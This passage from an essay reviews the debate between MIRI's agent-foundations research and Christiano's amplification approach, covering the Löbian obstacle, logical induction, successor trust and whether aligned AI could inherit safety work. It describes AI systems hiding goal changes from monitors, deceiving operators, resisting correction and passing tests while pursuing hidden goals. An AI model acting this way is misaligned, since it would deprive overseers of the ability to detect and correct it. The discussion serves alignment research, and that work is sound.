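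Gödel's theorem means that such a result needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar added an axiom asserting that there is an infinite set so large that the ordinary axioms cannot prove it exists. The outer HOL uses this axiom and the inner HOL doesn't, so the result only lets a stronger system trust a weaker one. This is the same limitation as in the example of the three generations.

They then addressed repeated trust with a technique called model polymorphism, using the example of an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. If every new version has to keep the update mechanism unchanged, the designers need to establish only once that the proof checker is sound and that what it proves is true. Updates that also change the update mechanism are harder to handle.

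For that case the system requires a proof that, for every number *t*, if there are *t* of these very large sets, one inside another, then the new version and its own later updates will behave safely for *t* updates. To trust this proof, the current version has to assume one more large set than the proof uses. But the current version also comes one update earlier, so its guarantee covers one more update, and the two differences cancel. Each version can apply the same rule to the next, so no version ends up with assumptions too weak to trust its successor. The full argument assumes an endless supply of large sets, which is a strong axiom but not an unusual one in set theory.

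MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the work was partly meant to find out where the engineering difficulties lay, since theory alone might be misleading about them. Fallenstein and Kumar met difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious, the most important of which came from HOL's use of definitions that apply to many types of object at once. They did not build a self-modifying system, which was the next step. MIRI planned to begin with toy agents inside the proof assistant.

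Fallenstein and Kumar cite a practical precedent, Milawa, a theorem prover that lets a user replace its whole proof checker after proving that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could have proved. So for some software, a proof can justify trusting a successor. But both examples involve requirements that people can write down exactly, and "never overwrite this file" is much easier to write down than what anyone would want from a general-purpose AI.

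### Logical induction

In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which used probability instead of proof. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises the probabilities as it keeps computing. The statements include unsolved conjectures about prime numbers, the outputs of programs that take a very long time to run, and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities.

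The idea comes from a stock market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's market price is treated as the statement's probability. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. The requirement is, roughly, that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. "Feasible" means computable in polynomial time, so that the work doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. If the prices kept being wrong in a way that a feasible strategy could detect, a trader could keep profiting from the error, so errors of this kind must eventually stop.

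An algorithm that meets this condition is called a logical inductor. It learns patterns in mathematical facts, often long before it could check the facts. When the facts look random, it learns to assign probabilities that match their frequencies. For example, it gives each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of about one in ten.

A logical inductor also trusts its later self, in a specific sense. On the assumption that its probability for a statement will be above 70 per cent on some later date, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 70 per cent. It doesn't have to know what its later probability will be, or why, so this is a form of Vingean reflection. In effect, the inductor expects longer thinking to improve its beliefs.

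*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents this as a substitute for the self-trust that is impossible in deductive logic. The inductor has only limited-precision access to its later beliefs, so the boundary at 70 per cent is slightly blurred. The blur is needed to handle sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 70 per cent". With a sharp boundary, that sentence would be false whenever its later probability was above 70 per cent, and the result would fail.

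This was an advance on the proof-based work, and it led to the favourable review that preceded Open Philanthropy's second grant. But it falls well short of what an AI system would need before building a successor. The theorem holds in the limit of endless computation and gives no time by which the inductor's trust becomes accurate, whereas a system deciding whether to switch on a successor has to be right on that occasion. The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, since it works through an ever-growing list of possible traders and searches by brute force for prices that none of them can exploit.

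The theorem also covers less than trust in a successor. It concerns beliefs, and the later self is the same algorithm after more computation, whereas a successor might have a different design and would choose actions in pursuit of a goal. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* collects later posts, including one titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". Researchers use "tiling" to describe an agent that builds successors on its own pattern, as identical tiles cover a floor.

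### Does the obstacle matter to agents that do not demand proof?

No one in the debate expected advanced AI to run on proofs alone, so the value of this work depended on whether its difficulties would also arise in other kinds of systems. Fallenstein and Soares had some evidence that they would. The argument for never pressing the button requires only that an agent have enough trust in its successor's reasoning, whether or not it uses proofs. Christiano, Yudkowsky and others had designed a system that used probabilities, partly to escape the Löbian obstacle, but it turned out to have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

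Limits on computing power do not remove the problem either. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. But the theorem concerns agents that write proofs about themselves and one another, so it does not show that an agent that reasons in some other way would face the same obstacle.

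Soares and Fallenstein also argued that something close to proof might be desirable when an AI system modifies itself, much as engineers use formal methods for autopilot software. Small risks add up over a long series of changes. If each of 1,000 changes independently had a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. This is a good reason to want high confidence, but formal proof is only one way to get it.

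Soares and Fallenstein concede in a footnote to the agenda that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors. They wanted to study successors separately because human reasoning is fallible and so much depends on this case. On that view, successor trust is mainly a demanding test for a general theory of reasoning, and Löb's theorem rules out one kind of answer.

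Later work has made progress mostly by tackling easier problems. Amin, in a 2026 paper, describes systems in which a language model proposes a change to a program and supplies a proof that the change preserves the required properties. A small checker outside the model's control accepts or rejects the proof. This resembles the easier version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system, in which the update mechanism never changes. It is a practical way to use a capable but untrusted system, provided that people can state the properties they want and never need to let the system replace the checker.

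*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* instead considers an agent that compares expected results and may misjudge which action its future self will think best. Under the proof's assumptions, any error in that judgement adds an equal error to the agent's conclusion about whether to modify itself. This result is reassuring, but it does not guarantee that the agent will leave its own design intact. A guarantee would require the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learned, in all the situations its self-modifications might lead to.

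People trust their own future judgement without proving anything about it, and they revise that trust when the judgement turns out to be poor. An AI system that treated its successors the same way would not need the principle that Löb's theorem rules out. It would need to judge evidence about its successors well, and no result so far gives a practical test of whether it does. Deferring the problem means letting a system make these judgements before such a test exists. Christiano was prepared to do this because he thought a human-level reasoner would make them correctly, as he wrote in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*.

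## Why did Christiano think aligned systems could inherit the problem?

On 17 November 2014, five weeks before MIRI released the agenda that defined HRAD, Christiano published his case for letting AI systems work out whether to trust their successors. The copy on his AI control blog is titled *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, while LessWrong's topic page *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the post as "Stable self-improvement as a research problem". Fallenstein replied for MIRI's side four days after the post was published.

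Christiano used "stable self-improvement" to mean building an agent that rationally pursues some goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably still pursues the same goal afterwards. He accepted the logical difficulty that Löb's theorem makes precise, and added that even the ordinary idea of truth causes trouble in logic. But he was not convinced that this made self-improvement an especially important safety problem. Deciding whether to build a successor is one of many decisions under logical uncertainty, and he thought a reasoner as good as a human would get it right.

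Christiano concluded that people could probably hand the problem safely to a human-level AI, which is inheritance. He also concluded that researchers would probably solve it on the way to human-level AI. That is a different kind of deferral, in which ordinary AI research produces the theory, or a good enough substitute, as a by-product.

### The argument from good estimates

Suppose that an agent A shares human values, and that its estimate of any quantity, in mathematics or in the world, is as good as a person's. Let U be a number that measures how good an outcome is by those values. A is thinking about an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. B might be a new AI that A could build, or A itself after some further experience. Christiano reasons as follows:

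1. To judge the outcome, A has to estimate how good things will be if B exists. In symbols, this is E[U | B exists], the expected value of U given B's existence.
2. That is a quantity like any other. Since A estimates as well as people do, it will not predictably guess too high or too low.
3. If B also tries to maximise U, A will correctly see that B's existence tends to be good.
4. A will therefore give B's existence the right weight when it decides what to do.

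None of these steps requires A to prove that everything B believes is true, because A, unlike MIRI's model agents, acts on its best estimate and doesn't need a proof.

The argument makes two strong assumptions, that A already has the right values and that it is already as good as a person at judging agents more capable than itself. People have little practice at judging such agents, so they may not be very good at it. Human-level judgment is still a reasonable standard for delegation, because if A wants the same things as MIRI's researchers and judges successors as well as they would, they lose nothing by giving it the job.

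Christiano considered two problems that might arise when A decided whether to modify itself. The agent might be careless, but he didn't take this worry very seriously, since an agent with accurate beliefs and human values would strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency. Or it might correctly see that no available change was safe enough and hold back, while competitors raced ahead and let their systems' values drift.

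*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would probably avoid doing so, because it would have reason to fear more capable systems, much as humans do. Salib allows that some systems might be unable to recognise the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve themselves without risk. The argument supports Christiano's expectation that a capable AI would be careful. But it applies to an AI with almost any goals, including goals humans would hate, so caution about successors is not evidence that a system is aligned.

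Christiano thought AI systems could also deal with the problem of competitors racing ahead, because an AI with human-level reasoning would be human-level at judging whether a system is reliable and at engineering reliable ones. That left the question of how much people would gain by doing the research years early instead of when it was needed. His intuition was that they would not gain much, and he said he had not seen a strong argument on the other side, but he presented this as a matter of degree.

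### How many changes, and which bugs?

MIRI wanted something close to proof partly because small risks add up over a long series of changes. Christiano thought this assumed far too many changes. Until AI systems do most of the work of designing AI, he argued, bugs are not catastrophic. After that, a handful of improvements makes the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply to a gain of more than 13 times, so the risk adds up over "tens" of changes at most. If each change carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 per cent for ten changes, compared with 63 per cent for 1,000.

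Christiano argued that the risks of many small changes do not simply accumulate when the changes are packaged into one improvement of 30 per cent, because the failures of related changes are highly correlated. He answered the possible objection that packaging does not remove the risk in each change by comparing the package to ordinary software, which also consists of many small features. Waiting to assemble a 30 per cent improvement also sacrifices little speed, since the system meanwhile runs at no less than 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, of the speed it could have had. The wait gives people and earlier systems time to test the package.

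Christiano worried most about bugs that leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended but subtly change what it is trying to achieve, because the resulting system may have a motive to hide the change. He thought designers could avoid these bugs much more easily than bugs in general, because several supervisory systems are unlikely to fail in the same unexpected situation and earlier versions of the AI can monitor their successors. Even deciding when to deceive somebody presumably takes a calculation, which a monitor might detect.

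He also doubted the comparison with computer security, which Soares would use in 2017 with the example of the C programming language. A program that writes past the end of its allotted memory does not normally rewrite itself in a subtle, harmful way unless an attacker has arranged it, and AI design generally has no attacker. This does not fully answer Soares, whose example was mainly about early choices that are hard to reverse. The hope of catching deception as it happens also depends on someone being able to read the system's calculations, which is much easier in a cleanly written program than in a trained neural network.

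### Would a mistake in reasoning become permanent?

Another objection was that an AI system might be unable to repair its own standards of reasoning. If its designers left out an important pattern of reasoning that humans accept, the system could regard that pattern as an error and design successors that reject it too. The result could be a system that reasons effectively about most things but never learns to reason about itself.

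Christiano was sceptical, arguing that a system that aims to make accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to them, just as it adopts laws of nature. He pointed out that people have argued over rules of logic and developed them to fit the facts. Even if evolution built some of those rules into human brains, it did so without using logic.

He thought people's trust in themselves has a similar basis. They trust their own judgement because they have seen how it performs, not because they start from an axiom that it is sound. They treat it much as they would treat a wise colleague's judgement, as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh. For example, if an agent learns that it gave a statement a probability of 49 per cent, and also learns that the statement is true, it believes the statement despite its earlier estimate.

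Christiano conceded that nobody knew how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what exactly it has learned when it does. He thought these questions were interesting but called for quite different techniques from MIRI's. He did not find methods for approving successors promising unless they also improved an agent's predictions. On MIRI's side, the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* had already granted that solving the paper's problems might not correspond to building realistic AI with stable goals, but replied that research has to start somewhere.

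Christiano's answer is stronger for logical uncertainty than for decision theory. If a system gives bad probabilities to mathematical statements, checking some of them will reveal the errors. But for the program that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, two decision theories can give the same prediction, that both copies will make the same move, but different answers about whether to cooperate. No prediction has failed, so a drive for accurate predictions gives the system no reason to change its decision theory. The correction would have to come from its values or its overseer.

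### An agent that acts on approval

Agent A shares human values by assumption. Christiano did not expect anyone to write those values down as a goal for a machine, and the systems he was trying to design did not need such a goal. He developed this alternative in blog posts such as "Approval directed agents" and "Act based agents". An act-based agent chooses each action by what its overseer would approve of, rather than by how well the action serves some distant goal of its own. The agent relies on the overseer for foresight, so it takes the first step of a three-year plan because the overseer would think that step sensible.

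He hoped that such an agent would fail gracefully. In his example, an overseer called Hugh is apathetic and rates the agent's proposed actions only superficially. The agent then works half-heartedly, and somebody soon notices, unless Hugh deliberately approves of actions that hide the mistake. An agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal is much more dangerous because it has a reason to conceal the error and resist anyone who tries to fix it.

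This changes the problem of self-modification as well. A goal-directed agent has to make sure that its successor will keep its goal. An act-based agent treats rewriting its own reasoning, changing how it makes decisions, or even changing its overseer as one more action, which it takes only if its present overseer would approve. The agent therefore doesn't need a formal theory of successors, but the overseer has to judge proposed changes well. An unaided person would soon find this impossible if the agent became much more capable than people, so Christiano needed a way to make the overseer more capable too.

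### Amplification and the training loop

Christiano's proposal, capability amplification, builds a more capable overseer by organising many copies of a weaker one that people already trust. This is similar to a manager dividing a large job among a team, except that the team members can all be copies of the same person or program.

In the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, one commenter worried that AI systems which learn to reason from humans would never get past human limits. Christiano replied that people can train an AI to do in milliseconds what takes a person an hour. If that AI is aligned, it can then put in an hour of its own work, and its successor can learn to produce the same result just as quickly. He hoped for a sequence of AI systems, each significantly smarter than the last, that still reasoned in ways humans would endorse if they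 knew more and thought faster.

With the intermediate steps filled in, the process goes like this:

1. A person works through tasks carefully, taking an hour over each.
2. Developers train an AI system to do what the person would do, or would approve of, after that hour. Suppose it takes ten milliseconds.
3. Many copies of the system work together on a harder task. In one hour of running time, a single copy can do 360,000 tasks of the kind that took the person an hour, so the group can consider far more than the person could.
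4. Developers train a second system to produce in milliseconds what the group would produce in an hour.
5. Copies of the second system form the next group, and the cycle repeats.

Training makes the work faster but doesn't improve the judgement behind it, so any improvement has to come from organising the copies. The process therefore depends on whether someone can break hard thinking into pieces that each copy can manage, and put the pieces back together without losing anything important.

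Christiano compared this requirement with MIRI's. Both approaches would break thinking into steps, but HRAD needs steps that programmers can describe explicitly and run on a computer, such as making one logical deduction or adjusting the probability of one hypothesis, while amplification only needs steps that a human can carry out. MIRI had to work out every response in advance, though Christiano granted that it would then have correspondingly better reason to trust the result. He claimed that solving agent foundations would definitely solve amplification but not the reverse, which would make amplification the easier problem. His questioner in the thread objected that a finished theory might tell an agent to search for whatever best satisfies its utility function, which wouldn't help a person who has no utility function.

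Christiano put the chance that his overall approach could work at about 50–50. In *My recent posts*, a roundup of his writing, he named a scheme called meta-execution as his leading candidate for amplification and added that it was "totally unclear how well it can work". The reply to the comment about human limits shows why he still preferred this approach to starting with the theory. At some point in the sequence, the overseers would be better than any human at questions about decision theory and logical uncertainty, and they could work on those questions before approving a successor whose safety depended on the answers.

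### The region of "good enough" behaviour

No training process copies its overseer perfectly, so every system in the sequence will get some things wrong. In a passage that Dewey quotes, Christiano argues that this need not be fatal. Even a system with a very poor understanding of people could guess that they would not approve of an AI killing its user. A disaster of that kind would happen only if the system were badly wrong about what humans want, or if its designers made a serious mistake in the framework they gave it.

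He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with the right interpretation at one point and a "massive crater" of good enough behaviours around it. A system anywhere in the crater will, for example, ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them. The user's answers improve the system's understanding, so all these systems eventually end up in the same place, and designers only have to build one that starts somewhere in the crater.

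The passage claims that the crater is wide, so a first attempt has a decent chance of hitting it, and that systems inside it move towards the centre. Width alone would be enough for a single AI system that people intended to use for a limited job and then switch off. For aligned systems to inherit the problem, they must also move towards the centre, because each system trains the next and passes on its errors.

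How much error accumulates depends on how much of the inherited error each system corrects. Suppose that each round of training adds one unit of error, and that each system, by consulting its overseers, removes half of the error it inherited. The total then never exceeds two units. If the systems remove nothing, the total is ten units after ten rounds and twenty after twenty. A small error in the first system is therefore tolerable if later systems correct enough of it, but without correction the total will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

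Whether a system can correct itself by asking questions also depends on the kind of error it has. A system that misunderstands which medical treatments people prefer can learn better by asking. But a system that has learned to care about getting favourable answers, and not about whether they are sincere, may manipulate the user while asking, and further questions will not correct it. Christiano's description assumes that such a system is outside the crater. That is reasonable as a definition, but designers still need a way to tell whether their own system is inside.

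Someone else in the thread asked whether a powerful AI would understand human preferences by default. The reply was that it very probably would, and that the main difficulties were its motivation and the reliability of its learning. Christiano's example about killing the user shows how little an AI needs to understand to avoid the worst actions, but it does not show that the AI will act on what it understands. In an act-based agent, the motivation to do so has to come from the training for approval.

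### A stepping stone

A machine-learning researcher, rather than Christiano or Dewey, gave the plainest statement in the 2017 thread of the idea that aligned systems could inherit the problem. The researcher had four years in the field and had earlier published an essay on the risks of approximate value learning. This commenter thought Dewey's post had left out a key argument, or perhaps taken it for granted. The argument was that learning to reason from humans could be a "stepping stone" to AI systems that were limited, or at least not superintelligent, and that people could use those systems for safety research, which might make much more progress on HRAD than MIRI had.

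The commenter asked Dewey whether he thought HRAD's problems did not need solving, or only that the best way to solve them was to use systems that had learned from humans. The commenter also asked MIRI what part it expected safe, advanced but not superhuman systems to play in HRAD, and what the argument was for doing the research now. Neither Dewey nor anyone from MIRI answered in the thread, so MIRI's only answer was the limited concession Soares and Fallenstein had made in the agenda.

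Leaving this question open was unfortunate, because a proof that advanced AI needs the theory would count heavily against Dewey if he thought the theory unnecessary, but hardly at all if he expected machines to develop it. The commenter did not side with Christiano either, and doubted that his approach would be competitive or could prevent errors from compounding.

### What inheritance needs

Beren (2020), in *The AI AI safety problem*, describes what people would gain if inheritance worked. A safe first AI would not rapidly improve itself unless it could solve the safety problem for its successors, so humans would mainly have to solve the problem once, at roughly human-level intelligence. They would not need a guarantee that covered every more powerful system in advance. This is reasoning by induction, and it requires a sound first case as well as a reliable step from each system to the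 next. For the first case, people would need a system that is:

- aligned enough to work on the problem honestly and accept correction;
- capable enough to do original research on reasoning and decision-making;
- available before someone builds a dangerous system without the theory;
- open enough to checking that people have good reason to trust its results.

Christiano's post had persuaded MIRI's side of more than one might guess from the later public debate. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein (2014) reported a significant shift towards Christiano's plan. Researchers would build an agent that was human-level at mathematical philosophy and let it improve itself some tens of times. The resulting, much smarter agent would then invent a way of making decisions that was reliable enough for rapid self-improvement. Fallenstein calculated that twenty improvements of 30 per cent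 would make the agent about 190 times better. Each version would watch the next and shut it down if it began to reason badly or to think about deceiving its predecessor.

Fallenstein thought this had a good chance of working if the first agent was aligned and reasoned as well as people do, but added a requirement that Christiano had not mentioned. The agent had to have a clean design that its makers, and therefore the agent itself, understood conceptually. Otherwise a parent agent could not be confident that its monitors would notice what its successor was doing. This requirement restores part of MIRI's case for theory, since a trained neural network does not come with such a design. The remaining dispute was whether anyone could build the first agent in time and know that it was good enough.

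According to Fallenstein, who cautioned that this account might be mistaken, Yudkowsky was mostly worried about alignment. Christiano agreed that the main difficulty was making sure the agent had the right goals, but was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help. Fallenstein found this condition fairly plausible for a clean design, in which people could look at how the system worked and see that it was trying to achieve whatever was in the part of its memory labelled "goals".

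Fallenstein worried more about capability, especially whether good reasoning in tests would carry over to strange new problems. Yudkowsky had at first suggested a test in which an agent would prove fifty interesting theorems and top mathematicians would spend a month reviewing them. If they found the theorems correct and insightful, he expected the agent to be able to improve itself enormously while keeping its goals, whether or not humans wanted those goals. Fallenstein replied that the agent would also have to cope with discovering that its basic picture of the world was wrong and with learning to think of itself as part of that world, which proving theorems would not test. Yudkowsky apparently moved a good way towards this view.

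Christiano thought these examples were essentially about making good predictions about the world, including about the AI systems one runs. An agent might predict well in some areas and badly in others, but he didn't think this was especially likely here, and he thought the usual techniques could prevent it. Humans might seem to support his view, since they handle unfamiliar problems well although evolution never selected them for mathematical philosophy. Fallenstein considered this point but argued that natural selection is much better than human engineers at making things robust, as trees that survive with holes in their trunks show. Human robustness may therefore not be a normal feature of intelligent systems.

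The timing condition depends partly on when AI systems start to change themselves. Yudkowsky expected them to help with low-level improvements well before they reached human level, much as compilers already help programmers. In that case, people might need some theory of self-modification before they had a system capable of inheriting the problem. Fallenstein answered that people could probably manage with a small protected layer that only humans could change. Christiano also expected AI to automate perhaps the great majority of current AI research tasks long before broadly human-level AI existed. If so, systems that might inherit the problem would be doing useful work sooner, but so would the systems of less careful developers.

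It is harder to trust an AI that knows more than the people checking it. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. Building the accelerator would at least test the design, but the faults in a theory of how to trust successors may appear only after a successor has used it. As Fallenstein pointed out, nobody can watch a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many went well. The best substitute Fallenstein could describe was a conceptual understanding of why the agent passed a wide range of tests, including some with planted bad habits of reasoning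 that it would have to find and reject. Even then, Fallenstein had a "lingering fear" that the real world would differ too much from the tests.

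## Would an early system be safe enough to inherit the work?

AI systems can take over work on the unfinished theory only if people first align one of them without that theory. In early 2017 Jessica Taylor described the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI as a choice between two kinds of AI. A messy AI comes from a search or a training process such as gradient descent, and nobody understands its inner reasoning. Designers build a principled AI from theory they understand, comparable to Bayesian probability theory. MIRI wanted researchers to work towards principled AI, while Christiano wanted to learn how to align messy AI.

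Taylor used "MIRI" to mean a combination of the views of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. She listed the intuitions behind each position because she thought people would agree more easily about how compelling an intuition is than about a whole research programme. Soares confirmed that the intuitions she listed for MIRI were close to his own.

Both sides thought that a very intelligent agent could have a silly goal, and that capable agents would by default gather resources and deceive their operators. They also expected the highest-scoring solution to most useful-sounding objectives to be strange and harmful, and thought that patching one such failure would usually lead to another. So Christiano's optimism did not come from a belief that AI would be friendly by default.

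### Can anyone align a messy system?

Taylor attributed to MIRI the view that people who are confused about a mental process can often resolve the confusion by finding the algorithm behind it. On this view, training a neural network doesn't reveal that algorithm. A network might learn to predict mathematical facts very well, but its developers would know no more about logical uncertainty than before, because the answer would be somewhere inside the network.

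Taylor's contrasting example was minimax, a method of choosing moves in a game by assuming the opponent will make the most damaging reply. Someone could have discovered it by noticing how people think when they play. If a program approximates minimax, its designers can explain a move by saying that an idealised human would have made it for the same reason. MIRI wanted to be able to explain a whole agent in this way. Developers who couldn't would need a quite different reason to believe their system was aligned, and MIRI found it hard to imagine one.

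Taylor thought the most important intuition concerned tasks without quick feedback. She called a task a learning problem if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of work. Developing the theory that MIRI wanted is not a learning problem in this sense, so a system that inherited the work would have to apply rules of reasoning it had learned on other tasks. People can do this, as when scientists make predictions about distant galaxies they can't observe directly. But if developers search for a program that does well on small tasks and hope that its reasoning carries over to large ones, they may find an agent that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

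She gave an extreme example in the comments. Suppose developers search for a short program that reads data from the internet and produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well on many games and machine-learning tasks. One short program that might succeed simulates a universe with random physics until a civilisation evolves there and finds a terminal connected to the outside. The civilisation could work out what the developers wanted and supply a policy that passed every test, then pursued the civilisation's own goals in the real world. Engineers are very unlikely to find this program, but the example shows that developers can't tell what a system is trying to do from good test results alone.

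In the account of Christiano's side, good reasoning may be as messy as biology and as hard to reduce to simple rules. AI researchers had often tried to formalise an idealised version of how people think, and this had not always produced the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggested that AI would do better by learning to reason. AI safety researchers were also a small part of the field, so they were unlikely to invent a separate kind of AI that outperformed everyone else's.

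He therefore wanted to take whatever technique made AI capable and find a way to direct it towards human values. If an unaligned system works because gradient descent finds settings that score well on competence, researchers should look for a system that works because gradient descent finds settings that score well on both competence and alignment. If they couldn't find one, he wanted a clear reason why. In his experience of technical research, problems were usually either solvable or impossible for a reason someone could state. For example, nobody can guarantee that a model will work on data noticeably different from its training data, because nobody can tell from the training data which models will carry over. If researchers found a similar obstacle to alignment, they would know which requirement to relax and could more easily persuade developers to coordinate.

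Taylor found the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling. She was somewhat optimistic about turning arbitrary AI capabilities into aligned ones, and pessimistic about the alternatives. If Christiano's approach failed, she expected its generality to be the reason, since finding one good design may be much easier than finding a way to align whichever design works best.

She also thought the two sides had converged on the problem of tasks without quick feedback, where Christiano favoured theoretical research too. Theorists might find an algorithm for learning rules that generalise, sound but too slow to use, and Christiano's training methods might turn it into a practical system. People would then need part of the theory to build the first aligned system, and could leave only the rest to that system.

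### How much confidence did MIRI want?

People at MIRI doubted that a messy system that learned to reason from humans would work, which is a much more serious objection than saying that it would leave a small risk. In the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*, Bensinger said that neither a demand for proof nor a wish to bring the risk almost to zero explained why they thought this approach was unlikely to be sufficient.

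MIRI (2016) had made only modest claims about what proofs could do for a realistic system. It said someone might prove that one component's error rate falls towards zero under certain assumptions, but that it was not yet clear how useful this would be.

Dewey agreed that every approach he knew, including HRAD, would fall well short of the certainty of a proof. Developers would need a basic explanation of why a design should be aligned, and enough theory and testing to believe that the actual system behaved as the explanation predicted. He thought successful HRAD research would probably let formal argument cover more of the gap, but he didn't see a difference in kind between the confidence it offered and that offered by other approaches. This means people don't need a complete theory before they trust the first system to inherit the work, but they do need some explanation of its good behaviour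 beyond its test results.

### Did Christiano's plan only look easier?

In the same thread, Wei Dai, an independent researcher known for his work on decision theory, suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently examined it without writing down their objections, and Christiano seemed to be the only person who could answer them. Dai thought the approach was among the most promising available, but that it was too early for Dewey to use it as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

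Another commenter replied that Christiano had also spent far fewer words than MIRI on justifying his approach. Dewey added that he found the arguments for Christiano's work easier to understand and more solid, even though only Christiano was making them. Dai answered that a justification stays simple until people raise difficulties. For example, if an overseer forbids a technique because it is dangerous, someone has to give a less simple explanation of how the AI will keep up with systems that use it. Dai also noticed that Christiano seemed to have raised his own estimate of the difficulty during 2016. This is modest evidence for Dai's view, since further thought had made the plan look harder.

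Christiano agreed that he had received less scrutiny, but said that his proposals were also easier to criticise because he was already writing pseudocode and code. He thought many of the problems people found in his approach would appear in MIRI's as well:

- **Reliability.** Solomonoff induction and logical induction can rely on hypotheses that work well for a long time and then fail badly, much as trained networks can. MIRI would have to prevent this too.
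- **Breaking up thought.** Both plans have to divide thinking into small steps.
- **Human values.** Christiano had given concrete definitions of what people would conclude after careful reflection, and critics had attacked them. Yudkowsky's corresponding idea, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Christiano thought it had escaped similar attacks because it was vague.

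If he was right, researchers had a good reason to work on the shared problems before MIRI's special topics, such as decision theory and self-reference.

Dai accepted that the difficulties over human values were similar, but said that people had criticised CEV as vague, so MIRI wasn't getting "a free pass". On reliability, he thought the comparison missed the purpose of the theory. He argued that if Solomonoff induction trusts dangerous hypotheses, it is probably the wrong ideal and researchers should replace it, as they should causal decision theory. Christiano expected some of the same remedies to work for both approaches. Researchers might learn to look inside hypotheses, or use several models and act only when they all agree.

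The sharpest disagreement was about Christiano's claim that a solution to agent foundations would also solve amplification. Dai thought these were different problems because they start from different agents. MIRI can design its starting agent to have clearly defined values and a structure suited to improving itself, while amplification has to start from a person who works for a short time and doesn't fully know their own values. A theory of how the designed agent should keep its values as it changes does not explain how a group of such people should divide up an arbitrary task.

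The two approaches also had different performance standards. As Dai understood it, MIRI's AI could be worse than some rivals at some tasks, as long as it was far ahead in a few important areas or the rest of the field adopted its design. Amplification was supposed to work "as well as an arbitrary competitor".

Christiano replied that his way of breaking up thought only had to be efficient enough to use during training, so it did not have to be competitive by itself. He offered to explain the reduction in more detail, but Dai still found it unclear, since people have no utility function for the theory to work with.

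Dai had the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Christiano needed the reduction to conclude that amplification was the easier problem, and although it might be correct, he had only sketched it. But Dai's criticism applies only to this method of producing a trustworthy system. If someone produced one by another method, its ability to inherit the work would not depend on the reduction.

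### Competing with systems that have no overseer

Dai doubted that Christiano's aligned systems could be competitive, meaning that they would perform about as well as unaligned systems built with the same resources. An aligned AI has to contain a human overseer or some process for working out human values, which makes it more complex than a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Dai expected this complexity to make the AI harder to design, program, maintain and secure. Developers would also have to preserve a complicated set of partly unknown values each time they improved the system. Meanwhile, a rival whose overseer didn't care about safety could let its AI use any technique that worked.

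In the comments on Taylor's post, Christiano said that the important question was how the extra work for alignment would grow. He hoped it would grow more slowly than the work of the AI research itself. Suppose that alignment adds 10 units of work to a project of 100. If both grow in proportion, a project of 10,000 units needs 1,000 units of alignment work. If the alignment work grows only with the square root of the project's size, it comes to 100 units, or 1 per cent of the project. Christiano thought both slower and proportional growth were plausible, though he leaned towards slower growth. He said he had seen no strong argument that the extra work would be nearer 1,000 per cent than 0.1 per cent.

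He knew of one case that might defeat his most ambitious aim. A translation program could learn to predict how people would rate a translation and then search for the one with the highest predicted rating. The search makes the program powerful, but it may find translations whose predicted ratings are mistakenly high. He had not found a safe version that performed as well, and conceded that there might not be one.

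Dai added that methods for aligning two techniques separately might not work on a system that combined them. Christiano hoped to handle the combinations that developers were likely to use, but agreed that some would create new problems and that he would need new concepts. Dai also doubted researchers would ever find a neat proof that competitive aligned AI was impossible. He expected such AI simply to take longer to build, for many messy reasons. Taylor thought repeated attempts would still be informative, since researchers might find within ten years that each aligned version of an algorithm lacked some source of power that the original had, which would be nearly as useful as a proof.

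This objection also applies to MIRI's plan. The machine-learning researcher who had described learning from humans as a stepping stone to HRAD thought that HRAD had the same difficulty with competitors, and was confused that MIRI seemed to disagree. Dai answered that HRAD might draw mainstream AI research away from opaque designs altogether. Another commenter thought that either approach could in principle make AI safe without making it much less competitive, but that both were very unlikely to. On this view, a careful developer could compete only by being ahead.

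A system could take over the theoretical work without being fully competitive. It would have to be good at research and available in time, but it wouldn't have to match careless rivals at trading, persuasion or warfare while it worked, provided that something else held those rivals back. If nothing does, an aligned system that starts slightly late may never get to use its results, whether developers built it by amplification or another method.

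### Do errors compound from one system to the next?

In May 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's critique of capability amplification. He later extended it in a comment on another writer's summary of Christiano's research, and warned that he was partly guessing at Christiano's views.

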